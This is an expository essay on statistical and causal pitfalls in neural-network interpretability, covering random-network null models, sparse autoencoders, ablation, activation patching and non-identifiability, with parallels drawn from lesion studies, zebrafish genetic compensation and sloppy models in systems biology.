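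### A dead salmon made of random numbers

Interpretability researchers can create an equivalent of the dead salmon by replacing a network's weights with random numbers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper since revised, gives a small example. The paper randomised all the weights in BERT, an older language model, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. It averaged each sentence's activations in each layer and extracted the directions along which these averages varied most. It then tested whether a sentence's position along each direction correlated with the review being positive or negative. Several correlations passed p < 0.05, although the randomised network had learned nothing.

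A correction for multiple comparisons would remove those correlations. The second half of the example is harder to dismiss. A probe, a simple classifier that reads some property from a network's activations, learned to tell positive from negative reviews using a random network, and it did better than chance on sentences it hadn't seen during training. A random network doesn't understand reviews, but the word "awful" always enters it as the same list of numbers, and the random layers leave a trace of the word that the probe can learn to connect with negative reviews.

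The paper separates four ways in which an interpretability result can go wrong:

- **Estimation error:** the result depends on the particular data or random starting values, or on a missing correction. This was the problem with the salmon.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the kind under consideration fits the network poorly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The paper treats this as the deepest problem.
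- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** for example, a researcher shows that a probe can read sentiment from the activations, and claims that the network computes sentiment.

The remedy it proposes for the mismatch is to compare the trained network with randomised ones instead of with guessing. A researcher applies the same method to B randomised copies and counts the number, k, that score at least as well as the trained network. Then

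p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches the network.

On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only those on the middle layers beat the randomised copies, and by much less than they beat a simple baseline. Probes on the randomised copies had some success at this task because a word's identity reveals a lot about its part of speech.

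### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few features, can also produce convincing results from a random network. They yield too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers often have a language model read passages in which a feature is active and write a description of it. To score the description, they show a language model passages with some words marked and ask it to use the description to pick out which marked words activate the feature. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

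Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. They then scored 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. To check that the test could fail, they also ran the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each word, so that no word had a consistent representation, and the scores fell to near chance.

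Random networks may have done so well because they preserve the sparse structure of text, in which any given concept appears in only a few places. Suppose that the activations x are a mixture Dz, where z records how strongly each concept is present, with nearly all entries zero, and D gives each concept a direction. A layer with random weights W turns x into Wx = (WD)z. This changes the concepts' directions but not z, so a sparse autoencoder can still find the concepts. Real layers also apply a non-linear function, but in small simulations random networks still preserved the sparse structure and sometimes seemed to strengthen it. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving or strengthening it matters more in language models.

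A label such as "active on the word *serendipitous*" may therefore be true of a random network. Heap and colleagues accept that the autoencoders could be accurately describing the little that such a network does. They object only to treating a high average score as proof that a feature reflects something the network learned. They also found a difference that the score did not capture. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in the random networks responded to only one or a few words at every depth.

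Some earlier experiments distinguished trained networks from random ones more successfully. Bricken and colleagues did so in 2023, using the same kind of score on single-layer models. Heap and colleagues saw a similar gap in their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not appear as sparsely as a rare word does, so a random network may not preserve it as neatly. If so, the usual scores are least trustworthy on language, where researchers use them most.

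Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, took the test a step further by leaving the language model alone and randomising parts of the autoencoder. In one version they fixed every feature's direction at random. In another they fixed at random the weights that determine when each feature is active. In a third they let each direction move, but only within a set distance of its random starting point. They trained the rest of each autoencoder as usual and compared it with a fully trained one:

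| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Score for feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Reading concepts from single features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version is less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A direction that meets this limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a true feature that was perpendicular to its starting point, so training could have moved many directions much closer to true features. The versions with completely fixed parts don't have this weakness.

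Korznikov and colleagues also tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. So an autoencoder can reconstruct its data well while missing most of the features that generated it.

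### Choosing a null model

"Random network" can mean several things, and comparing the trained network with each kind rules out a different explanation of the result. In the table, a block is one layer's attention heads and neurons, embeddings are the learned lists of numbers that represent words as they enter the network, and a checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during training.

| Null model | What beating it rules out |
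|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture, the data and the method produce the result without any training |
| All weights random except the embeddings | The embeddings already contain the result |
| One block reset to random weights | The result is the same without anything that block learned |
| Early checkpoint | The result was already there before the network acquired the ability in question |
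| Trained network with shuffled labels | The probe can find a pattern in any set of labels |

The right comparison network depends on the claim being tested. Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that probes could read the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. Comparing the model with a fully random network can't show whether its transformer blocks work out these locations, because full randomisation also scrambles the embeddings, which may have picked up geography from training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore repeats the experiment on a small Pythia model, keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the blocks.

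The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and for about 38% after passing through all the random blocks. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the final layers. So the layers add some geographic information, but the embeddings supply most of what the probe reads. A researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited all of it to the layers.

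Resetting one block is a more precise test, but it carries a risk similar to that of overstimulating the worm neuron. Later blocks may receive values unlike any in training, and that alone may make the result disappear. A researcher could check whether the activations after the reset block stay within their usual range.

Early checkpoints are useful when an ability appears partway through training. If an explanation of how a network adds fits just as well at a checkpoint that can't yet add, it doesn't explain the addition. A checkpoint from before any training is less informative than it seems, because training also changes the overall size of the weights. Heap and colleagues found that the trained model resembled random networks with weights of matching size more closely than it resembled its own untrained version. They suspect that the size of the weights accounts for this. If so, part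 of any difference between a network and its untrained version may have nothing to do with what the network learned.

Most of these tests take little compute. Shuffling labels or resetting a block doesn't require retraining the network, so compute is seldom a good reason to leave them out.

### Why passing is a low bar

A random network lacks everything that training produces, so a result that beats it shows that training affected what was measured. The proposed explanation may still describe that effect wrongly. Similarly, a live salmon's scan would differ from a dead one's, but it would be wrong to explain the difference by saying that the live salmon can judge people's emotions.

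The "Donkey Kong transistor", which only one of the chip's games seemed to need, would easily pass a test that compares the chip with randomly wired copies. A randomly wired chip wouldn't run any of the games, so it would contain no such transistor. The label is still wrong, even though the difference between the chips is real. Two incompatible explanations of the same network can also both pass, and then the test gives no reason to prefer either.

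A tiny p-value does not mean a large effect. In the geography experiment, the trained network's final layers were about 25 standard deviations above the random networks, mainly because the random networks varied so little. Researchers should report how much the trained network adds, as well as whether the addition is statistically significant.

Failing a null test isn't conclusive either. BERT may well represent the sentiment of a review, and its advantage over the random copies did rise in the later layers. But individual words reveal so much of the sentiment that a probe does nearly as well on those untrained copies. A better test would use a question that can't be answered from the words alone, such as who bit whom in "the dog bit the man".

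## What does breaking or changing a part show?

When a probe does better on a trained network than on every random network, it has found information that training put there, but the network may never use that information. Hu and colleagues describe unused information in both brains and networks. Researchers can tell what category of object a person is looking at from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will classify the object. Language models also encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. To find out whether a system uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change that information and see what else changes.

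Biologists can break or change a part in several ways. A lesion destroys tissue. A knockout disables a gene permanently, while a knockdown leaves the gene intact and blocks its product. Drugs and light can silence neurons temporarily. Any of these can show that a part is causally relevant, meaning that changing it changes the behaviour, but this doesn't establish what causal role the part plays. Interventions can also miss a part that matters or implicate one that doesn't.

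### When either part will do

Suppose a system produces an output whenever part A or part B is working.

| Parts removed | Output if either part suffices | Output if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| A | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No |
| A and B | No | No |

A researcher who removes one part at a time from the "either" system will score each part at 0%, although together they produce the whole output. In the "both" system, she will score each part at 100%. The scores add up to 0% in the first system and 200% in the second, so they can't be each part's share of the output.

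Removing A and B together reveals the redundancy. She can also remove both and then restore one, which shows that the restored part is sufficient alone. But she has to suspect the right pair first, because even the microprocessor's 3,510 transistors form more than six million pairs.

The primate brain has a similar pair of areas. *Methods matter*, a guide to temporary and permanent lesions in animals, describes how the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus each connect directly to the brainstem circuitry that moves the eyes. Electrically stimulating either area makes the eyes jump. An animal that loses one area has trouble making these movements for a while and then recovers, but losing both causes lasting trouble. If either area were always enough on its own, losing one should have caused no trouble. The brain evidently needs time to adjust, so the result of an experiment can depend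 on how long after the lesion the researcher tests the animal.

### Sudden silencing and permanent loss

When lesions and temporary silencing give different results, neuroscientists have usually blamed the lesions. An animal can relearn the task after a lesion or find another way to do it, which hides what the missing area used to do. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, showed that temporary silencing can mislead too, even though it leaves no time for relearning. To rule out relearning, they studied skills that an animal can't practise by accident.

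Otchy and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for a reward. Earlier work had found that rats could still do this after losing their motor cortex, even when first tested 5–10 days after the operation. But when Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the motor cortex of five trained rats, the rats' performance collapsed, although the injections targeted a much smaller area than the lesions had destroyed. One of these rats later had its motor cortex lesioned, and ten days afterwards it pressed the lever as well as ever. In five other rats, stimulating the area with light also disrupted the skill, although the same stimulation produced no visible movement in a resting rat.

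The team then did a similar experiment on zebra finches, whose song circuits are much better understood. An area called Nif sends signals to another called HVC, which is thought to set the timing of the song. Five birds with Nif destroyed on both sides began singing again two days later, and their songs were close to normal. When the team silenced Nif with the drug muscimol in five other birds, those birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds, or of adults without an HVC. To check whether the drug had caused this by leaking into HVC, the team injected the same dose slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, and the songs did not change.

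A better explanation was that HVC stops working properly when its input from Nif suddenly disappears. To test this, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain with an electric current. They focused on the four of eleven birds in which the current destroyed more than 80% of Nif. HVC's spontaneous activity dropped sharply and recovered over the following hours. Some of the first songs were badly degraded, but by the second day the songs were normal again and HVC's activity during singing had largely regained its old pattern. The more of Nif the current had destroyed, the more HVC's activity changed at first, which suggests that the loss of input, not the current itself, caused the disruption.

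They also built a simple model of HVC as a chain of neurons, each setting off the next. Without Nif's input, many neurons in the chain failed to fire, so the simulated song slowed down or stopped early. When they let each neuron adjust its sensitivity to regain its usual level of activity, the chain worked again. The real birds' songs also slowed down and broke off early before recovering. Otchy and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same recovery.

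A part is permissive if the behaviour needs its activity at that moment but the part supplies none of the essential information or computation. An instructive part supplies some. A computer's power cable is permissive for arithmetic, because unplugging it stops the arithmetic even though the cable does none of the computation. Nif and the motor cortex appear to be permissive for these particular skills once the animals have learned them, but both areas contribute to learning the skills and may be instructive in other behaviours.

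A restored behaviour doesn't prove that the original mechanism is back. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* reports an experiment that permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in the song circuit of finches. The birds sang badly for 30 to 90 days, then recovered a song very similar to the original, although some activity in HVC stayed abnormal. *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) reports that Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, was unsurprised by the Otchy experiments, since any manipulation of a changing system may show only part of what is happening.

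### A missing gene that the fish replaces

Permanent removal gave the misleading answer in zebrafish, so the rats and finches don't show that it is always more trustworthy than temporary silencing. Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues studied *egfl7*, a gene active in blood vessels, in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* (2015). They knocked it down with a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that stops cells from turning the gene's RNA copies into protein. This cut the protein by about 80% and left embryos with severe vessel defects. Fish with a mutation that disabled the gene had almost no defects. Fewer than 5% had brain haemorrhages, and the mutants grew into fertile adults.

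Rossi and colleagues found that the mutation protected fish from the morpholino. If the morpholino had harmed the embryos in some unrelated way, as morpholinos sometimes do, it should have harmed mutants just as badly, since they have no working gene to lose. The team bred fish that each carried one damaged copy of the gene, injected the offspring and picked out 32 with vessel defects. If the mutation made no difference, about 8 should have had two normal copies, 16 one damaged copy and 8 two damaged copies. The actual numbers were 17, 12 and 3. At half the dose, only one of 42 defective embryos had two damaged copies, while eight of ten normal-looking embryos did.

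To find out how, they measured more than 6,000 proteins. Only one, Emilin3a, differed clearly between mutants and normal fish. It was more than five times as abundant in the mutants, and it shares an important section with the missing protein. Knocked-down embryos did not make extra Emilin3a. When the researchers gave these embryos RNA for proteins of this family, a significant proportion escaped the circulation defects. This rescue is stronger evidence than the correlation alone because it shows that the proposed substitutes can do at least part of the missing protein's job.

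Later work explained why only the mutants compensate. According to *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure*, the decay of faulty RNA copied from the damaged gene triggers compensation. A mutant that makes no such RNA should therefore not compensate, and Max Planck PhDnet's *Nature favours Nonsense* (2019) reports that *Egfl7* mutants of this kind did not compensate and had strong vessel defects. Two ways of permanently disabling the same gene thus gave opposite results, and a researcher who had tried only one would have reached the right conclusion only by luck.

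The same effect occurs with genes other than *egfl7*. *Genetic compensation triggered by actin mutation prevents the muscle damage* (Sztal, McKaige and colleagues, 2018) found that zebrafish with a mutated muscle gene had only mild defects because a related gene became more active. But compensation doesn't occur in every mutant, and *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* notes that it can be present in older fish and absent in younger ones. It also doesn't explain every mismatch between mutants and knockdowns. At two and four times the dose used in the main experiment, Rossi's morpholino activated p53, a gene whose activation is often a sign of unrelated harm. Rossi and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the dose below the level that activates p53, and low enough that it causes no further defects in fish that already lack the gene. *Fish mutant, where is thy phenotype?* (Balciunas,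 2018) suggests confirming a visible defect in a mutant with a second, independent mutation or a knockdown.

### Silencing one hemisphere or both

Combining interventions can also show how parts work together. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, studied a region at the front of the mouse brain that is active while the animal waits to move. In the usual task, a mouse feels the position of a pole with its whiskers, waits a second or two, then licks left or right for water. During the wait, neural activity in both hemispheres predicts which way the mouse will lick.

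Li and colleagues used light to silence the region briefly in one hemisphere or in both. They also cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres. Different accounts of how the brain maintains the plan predict different results.

| Account | After silencing one side | After silencing both | After cutting the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side keeps its own plan without help | That side stays disrupted | Both stay disrupted | Both keep the plan |
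| Each side needs the other | Both stay disrupted | Both stay disrupted | Both lose the plan |
| Some other region restores the plan | That side recovers | Both recover | Both keep the plan |
| Each side can keep the plan and restore the other's | That side recovers | Both stay disrupted | Both keep the plan |

The silenced side recovered quickly when the other side was intact. Neither side recovered when the researchers silenced both. After the cut, each side could maintain its activity. Only the last account predicts all three results, and no single column of the table would have been enough to identify it.

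Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), who included two members of the team, later found in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks* that the answer depends on the mouse. They silenced one hemisphere while recording from both in 39 mice. In many mice, each hemisphere kept its plan while the other was silent. In some others, silencing the left hemisphere wiped out the plan on the right, but silencing the right hardly affected the left. These mice felt the pole with their right whiskers, which send signals to the left hemisphere. When the researchers trained other mice with the pole on the left, the left hemisphere depended on the right instead.

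Both hemispheres held the same information in nearly every trial, so a probe would have detected what looked like a spare copy in every mouse. The spare was useful only if it survived the disturbance of the other side. Silencing one side reduced correct choices only from 83.9% to 77.3% on average, but how well the plan recovered varied widely. An interpretability researcher could miss similar differences by averaging the effect of an ablation over many prompts, or by assuming that two networks trained on the same task divide the work in the same way.

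### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long used a different way of combining lesions. If a stroke leaves one patient unable to remember words but able to remember faces, the reason may be only that words are harder to remember, so any damage affects them first. A second patient who can remember words but not faces rules out that explanation. Such a pair of cases is called a double dissociation.

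A double dissociation shows only that each task depends on something the other can do without, not that each task has its own mechanism. In the cash register, adding 15 and 15 requires a carry from units to tens, and adding 50 and 60 requires a carry from tens to hundreds. Breaking the tooth on the units wheel makes the first sum come out as 20 instead of 30, while the second is still 110. Breaking the tooth on the tens wheel instead leaves the first sum right and makes the second come out as 10. This is a perfect double dissociation, but the register doesn't have separate mechanisms for small and large sums. Both teeth carry, and both sums use the same keys and wheels.

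Even that conclusion requires each lesion to affect only the area it targets. If silencing an area disrupts another area downstream, as silencing Nif disrupted HVC, the dissociation may be due to the downstream disruption. The psychologist David Plaut found a further problem in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), using a neural network that had learned to connect written words with their meanings. Damaging one set of connections harmed abstract words more than concrete ones, and damaging another set did the reverse, although the network used both sets for both kinds of word.

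### Compensation within a single run

When researchers ablate part of a language model, later parts often make up for some of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) showed that removing one attention layer could lead another to compensate.

The model's weights stay fixed after the damage, and later layers produce different outputs because they receive different numbers. The name can mislead by suggesting that the network notices the damage and reorganises itself, as a fish embryo does over hours by making more of another protein. Suppose an attention head adds 4 points to the score of the correct answer, a later head subtracts half of whatever the first one added, and other parts contribute 3 points.

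- With the head in place, the score is 3 + 4 − 2 = 5.
- With the head ablated, the score is 3 + 0 − 0 = 3.

The ablation lowers the score by 2, although the head contributed 4 directly. Both numbers are correct, but the direct contribution measures what the head itself added to the score, while the ablation measures how much the network's answer depends on the head. A researcher can isolate the direct contribution by holding the later head at its usual output while ablating the earlier one.

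In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of various families and sizes. It was usually incomplete, and its size varied a lot from prompt to prompt. Part of it came from a routine step that rescales the activations before the final answer. When a large contribution disappears, this step can make the remaining ones larger. Some self-repair therefore has little to do with backup parts, so a small ablation effect isn't enough to show that one exists.

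The finch results suggest that ablation may overstate what a component does. Unless researchers retrain the network, its later layers never adjust to the missing component, however long it stays ablated. Ablation is therefore closer to a sudden injection of muscimol than to a lesion from which the animal has had time to recover. Brief retraining after the ablation would allow an adjustment, but it might also teach the network a new way to do the task.

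### What to put in a part's place

Researchers who ablate a component still have to pass some number to the next layer in its place, and their choice of number affects the result. Suppose a component outputs values between 9 and 11 on every input, and later layers need a value of about 10 to work properly. Replacing its output with zero breaks the model, so the component looks essential, but replacing it with the average, 10, changes almost nothing, so the component looks irrelevant.

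Suppose replacing a component's output with zero harms the network's performance, but replacing it with its average does little harm. Then the network needs the component's steady output but hardly uses its small variations from one input to the next. In Otchy and colleagues' terms, the component looks permissive. If both replacements do equal harm, the variations probably carry information that the network uses.

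Researchers who use activation patching also have to choose a second input and a way of measuring the effect. Zhang and Nanda compared such choices in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2024) and found that they could lead to different conclusions about which components matter. For example, some researchers corrupt the original prompt by adding random noise to its embeddings, and others swap in a different but sensible word, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower". The swap gives the model a kind of input it has seen before, while random noise may not.

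The measure can change the verdict even when the patch is identical. A language model gives each possible answer a score, and the difference between two scores determines how much more likely one answer is than the other. If Paris and Rome are the only candidates and d is the score for Paris minus the score for Rome, then

probability of Paris = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose a patch raises d by 4 on two prompts. On the first, d starts at −6, so the probability of Paris rises from 0.2% to 12% and the model still answers Rome. On the second, d starts at −1, so the probability rises from 27% to 95% and the answer changes. Counting changed answers would show no effect on the first prompt and a complete effect on the second, while the score difference shows the same effect on both. The score difference is better for studying what the component contributes, but the changed answer matters more for knowing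 what users will see.

### Patching a direction that the network doesn't use

Since features are often directions in activation space, researchers also patch a single direction and leave the rest of the activations unchanged. This is more precise than replacing a whole layer, but it can create an effect that doesn't occur when the model runs normally.

Suppose part of a network holds two numbers, u and v. u is 1 when the prompt mentions a landmark in Paris and −1 when the landmark is in Rome, but no later layer uses it. v is always 0 in normal runs, but if it rose above 0, later layers would make the answer "Paris" more likely. The network computes the city elsewhere.

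A researcher now patches from the Eiffel Tower prompt, where (u, v) is (1, 0), into the Colosseum prompt, where it is (−1, 0). If she replaces u, v or both, v remains 0 and the answer doesn't change. Then she patches along the diagonal direction, which replaces the sum u + v and keeps the difference u − v. The sum becomes 1 and the difference stays at −1, so u is now 0 and v is 1. The later layers read v, so the model answers "Paris". The patch changes the answer by combining u, which tracks the city but has no effect on the answer, with v, which can affect the answer but is normally inactive. She could therefore mistake the diagonal direction for the one that stores the city.

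Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), and reported cases of it in language models. Wu and colleagues disputed the label in a published reply in 2024. They argued that explanations anyone would want to accept also count as illusions under this definition, and that the reported cases resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches. The reply gives good reason not to dismiss every patched direction that fits the definition. But the direction in the example above still fails as an explanation, because it has no effect on the model's normal answers. One warning sign in that example is that patching part of the activations had a larger effect than patching all of them.

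Another warning sign is that v took a value it never has in normal runs. Grant and colleagues showed in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025) that common interventions often push a network's activations outside their natural range. They consider this harmless when the change lies in directions that don't affect the behaviour, but harmful when it activates normally inactive pathways. They also adapted a training method to keep the altered activations closer to natural ones, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

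Checking each activation separately may not reveal that a patch has created a combination that never occurs in normal runs. For example, if two activations are always equal in normal runs, a patch could set one to 3 and the other to −3, even though each value might be common on its own. For the same reason, Craver and his co-authors asked that an experimenter's stimulation of a worm neuron match the neuron's natural pattern of firing.

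### Working out what a part does

In each biological case, researchers made progress by stating what rival accounts predicted and then combining interventions. If the morpholino was simply toxic, it should have harmed mutants too. If Nif's input was supporting HVC, HVC's activity should have collapsed and recovered along with the song. Hu and colleagues want such predictions for neural networks to cover where and when an effect should appear, and what should and shouldn't change.

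Suppose a researcher finds an attention head that helps a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". She saves the head's output on that prompt and patches it into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the answer changes from Rome to Paris. This shows that the head's output affects the answer, but the head might be passing on either the identity of the landmark or the name of the city. She can test which by patching the saved output into a run on a different question.

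| Prompt receiving the saved output | If the head passes on the landmark | If the head passes on the city |
|---|---|---|
| "The Colosseum is in the city of" | Rome changes to Paris | Rome changes to Paris |
| "The Colosseum is made of" | Stone changes to iron | Stone stays |

She can also check where in the model "Paris" becomes readable. If the head passes on only the landmark, a later part of the model still has to work out the city, so "Paris" should become readable only in later layers. If the head passes on the city, "Paris" should be readable in the head's output. Under both accounts, the model should also keep answering the first prompt with a city, and its answers to prompts without a landmark should hardly change.

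She should then ablate the head. If the answer survives, she can ablate it together with any later heads whose output changed, to see whether they compensated for it. Replacing the head's output first with zero and then with its average would show whether the model depends on the information the head carries or only on its average output. Comparing the patched activations with normal ones would show whether the patch created an unnatural state. If the second prompt produces nonsense instead of "stone" or "iron", neither account predicted the result, and she should check whether the patch caused it before proposing a third role for the head.

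## Can different mechanisms fit the same evidence?

A researcher with two explanations of an attention head can look for an experiment where they predict different results, but she can't design one to test an explanation nobody has thought of, which might fit all her results too. Two teams can therefore use sound methods on the same system and arrive at incompatible explanations. Systems biologists, who build mathematical models of the chemistry inside cells, faced this problem long before interpretability researchers did.

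### Two rates and one measurement

Suppose a cell makes *a* copies of a gene's RNA every hour, and each copy yields *b* molecules of protein before it decays. The cell then makes *a* × *b* molecules of protein an hour. If a biologist measures only the protein and finds 600 molecules an hour, *a* and *b* could be 20 and 30, or 60 and 10. She can't determine which by measuring the protein more precisely, because only the product *a* × *b* is identifiable from her data.

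She needs an experiment that changes one rate alone, and even then some changes are useless:

| Experiment | Output if a = 20, b = 30 | Output if a = 60, b = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 600 | 600 |
| A drug halves a | 300 | 300 |
| She adds 10 RNA copies an hour | 900 | 700 |

Halving a halves the output whatever the value of a, so the result doesn't reveal what a was. Adding a known number of copies reveals b, because each new copy yields b molecules. If ten extra copies an hour produce 300 extra molecules an hour, b must be 30.

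This is a failure of structural identifiability, because the structure of the model causes the problem. *Sloppiness* (Jagadeesan, Raman and Tangirala, 2023) distinguishes it from a failure of practical identifiability, where perfect data would give the answer but the real data are too poor. In the paper's example, the output is the sum of two quantities that decay at rates of 1 and 10 per second. After half a second, less than 1% of the faster-decaying quantity remains, so a rate of 9 for that quantity produces almost the same curve as a rate of 11. Either failure makes a problem ill-posed by the mathematician Jacques Hadamard's definition, which *Reverse engineering and identification in systems biology* (Villaverde and Banga, 2014) cites. A well-posed problem has a solution that is unique and stable, meaning that small errors in the data don't change it much.

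### Sloppy models

Most models of cells have far more than two unknown rates. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, collected 17 published models of processes such as the cell cycle, circadian rhythms and metabolism. Each had between about ten and more than 200 parameters. The team wanted to know how much a model's behaviour changes when its parameters θ move away from their published values θ*. They measured the change as

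χ²(θ) = average of ½ [(y(θ, t) − y(θ*, t)) / σ]²

Here y(θ, t) is the amount of a substance at time t, and σ is its largest amount. The average runs over all substances, experimental conditions and times. χ² is zero at the published values and grows as the curves move apart.

Close to θ*, the shape of χ² depends on its second derivatives, which form a square table called the Hessian:

H_jk = ∂²χ² / (∂ log θ_j ∂ log θ_k)

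Each entry of the Hessian measures how sharply the mismatch curves upwards when a modeller changes parameters j and k by small percentages. Its eigenvectors are combinations of parameter changes, and their eigenvalues measure how strongly the behaviour responds to each combination. Modellers call a combination with a large eigenvalue stiff and one with a small eigenvalue sloppy.

If the mismatch in the protein example is ½(log a + log b − log 600)², all four entries of its Hessian with respect to log a and log b are 1, and the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The stiff combination, with eigenvalue 2, raises both rates by the same percentage and so changes the output. The sloppy combination, with eigenvalue 0, raises one rate and lowers the other by the same factor, which leaves the product at 600.

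In all but one of the 17 models, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. The distance a modeller can move for a given mismatch is proportional to one over the square root of the eigenvalue, so in these models she could move more than 1,000 times as far in the sloppiest direction as in the stiffest. The eigenvalues were spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no gap separating the important parameter combinations from the unimportant ones. Most combinations involved many parameters, so she couldn't simplify a model by deleting a few unimportant parameters.

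One of the 17 models, by Brown and colleagues, describes how rat cells respond to growth factors. They fitted its 48 parameters to 68 measurements from 14 experiments, and the 95% confidence interval for every parameter still spanned more than a factor of 50. Yet the model made precise predictions about how the cells would respond to new interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them. The predictions depended on the stiff combinations of parameters, which the fit had determined, just as the biologist can be sure of 600 without knowing a or b.

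Measuring the parameters one at a time would have worked much less well. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated that, for one prediction involving 24 of the parameters, experimenters would have to measure all 24 to within 25%. If they measured 23 that precisely but knew the last only to within a 1,000-fold range, the prediction would probably be useless. This was true for about 18 of the 24 parameters when each was the one left imprecise. A biologist could therefore know every parameter in this pathway more precisely than Brown's team did and still predict its behaviour less accurately.

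A precise prediction doesn't prove that the model has the right parts either. Gutenkunst and colleagues warn that one pathway in a model, with suitably adjusted parameters, may stand in for two parallel pathways in the cell.

### Experiments that expose what a model leaves out

Gutenkunst and colleagues concluded that modellers should focus on the quality of their predictions rather than on parameter values. Others objected that sloppiness isn't a fixed property of a model. *Cause and Cure of Sloppiness in Ordinary Differential Equation Models* (2014) disputes the claim that sloppiness is universal and prevents reliable estimates. Jagadeesan and colleagues credit this work with showing that both the model and the experiment cause sloppiness. They found that their own two-rate example stopped being sloppy when they changed the starting amounts. They also point out that badly chosen data can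 make even a linear model sloppy, although *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (2007) gives fitting a plane to data as an example of a problem that isn't sloppy.

Well-chosen experiments might therefore identify the parameters after all. Apgar and colleagues used simulations to search more than 160,000 possible experiments on the growth-factor model and found five that together would determine all 48 parameters to within 10%, as White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) describe in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*. None of the five was enough alone, but together they were sufficient because each left different combinations of parameters uncertain.

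White and colleagues doubted that this would work on a real cell, because every model leaves something out. Brown's model treats each enzyme reaction as a single step, whereas the enzyme first binds its target and then releases the product. White's team added the binding step, which raised the number of parameters to 70, and used the resulting model as a stand-in for a real cell. When they fitted the simpler model to the five experiments, its parameters came out precisely, but it predicted less well than it had when its parameters were uncertain. They found the same with models of DNA repair.

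The five experiments magnify the effects of parameters that usually hardly matter, but they can also magnify the effects of steps that the model omits. The simpler model's parameters then become distorted to compensate for those steps, so a precise estimate may still be wrong. White and colleagues recommend comparing several models with different amounts of detail, which seems wiser than trying to perfect one. But the "reality" in their study was itself a fairly simple model.

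### One rhythm, many circuits

We can't infer from a model's sloppiness whether real organisms also differ in the parameters that the model can't determine. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, studied a small circuit that produces a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. They simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit, varying the connection strengths and the properties of each neuron. Versions with widely different parameters produced virtually indistinguishable rhythms.

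Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether real circuits vary like this and whether a database of simulations could settle the matter. Measurements in animals have since answered part of the objection. *Correlations in Ion Channel mRNA in Rhythmically Active Neurons* reports that neurons in the crab *Cancer borealis* differ up to five-fold in their RNA for ion channels, the pores that control a neuron's electrical activity. The amounts of certain channels rise and fall together, which suggests that neurons compensate for a change in one by adjusting another.

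Each crab also has two copies of one of these neurons, the PD neuron. *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* describes a channel gene whose activity varied three- to four-fold between crabs but matched closely between the two PD neurons of the same crab. If the variation were only measurement error, the two neurons in one crab should have differed as much as neurons from different crabs. In 2018, Calabrese's *Inconvenient Truth to Principle of Neuroscience* described Prinz's result as a broadly accepted principle.

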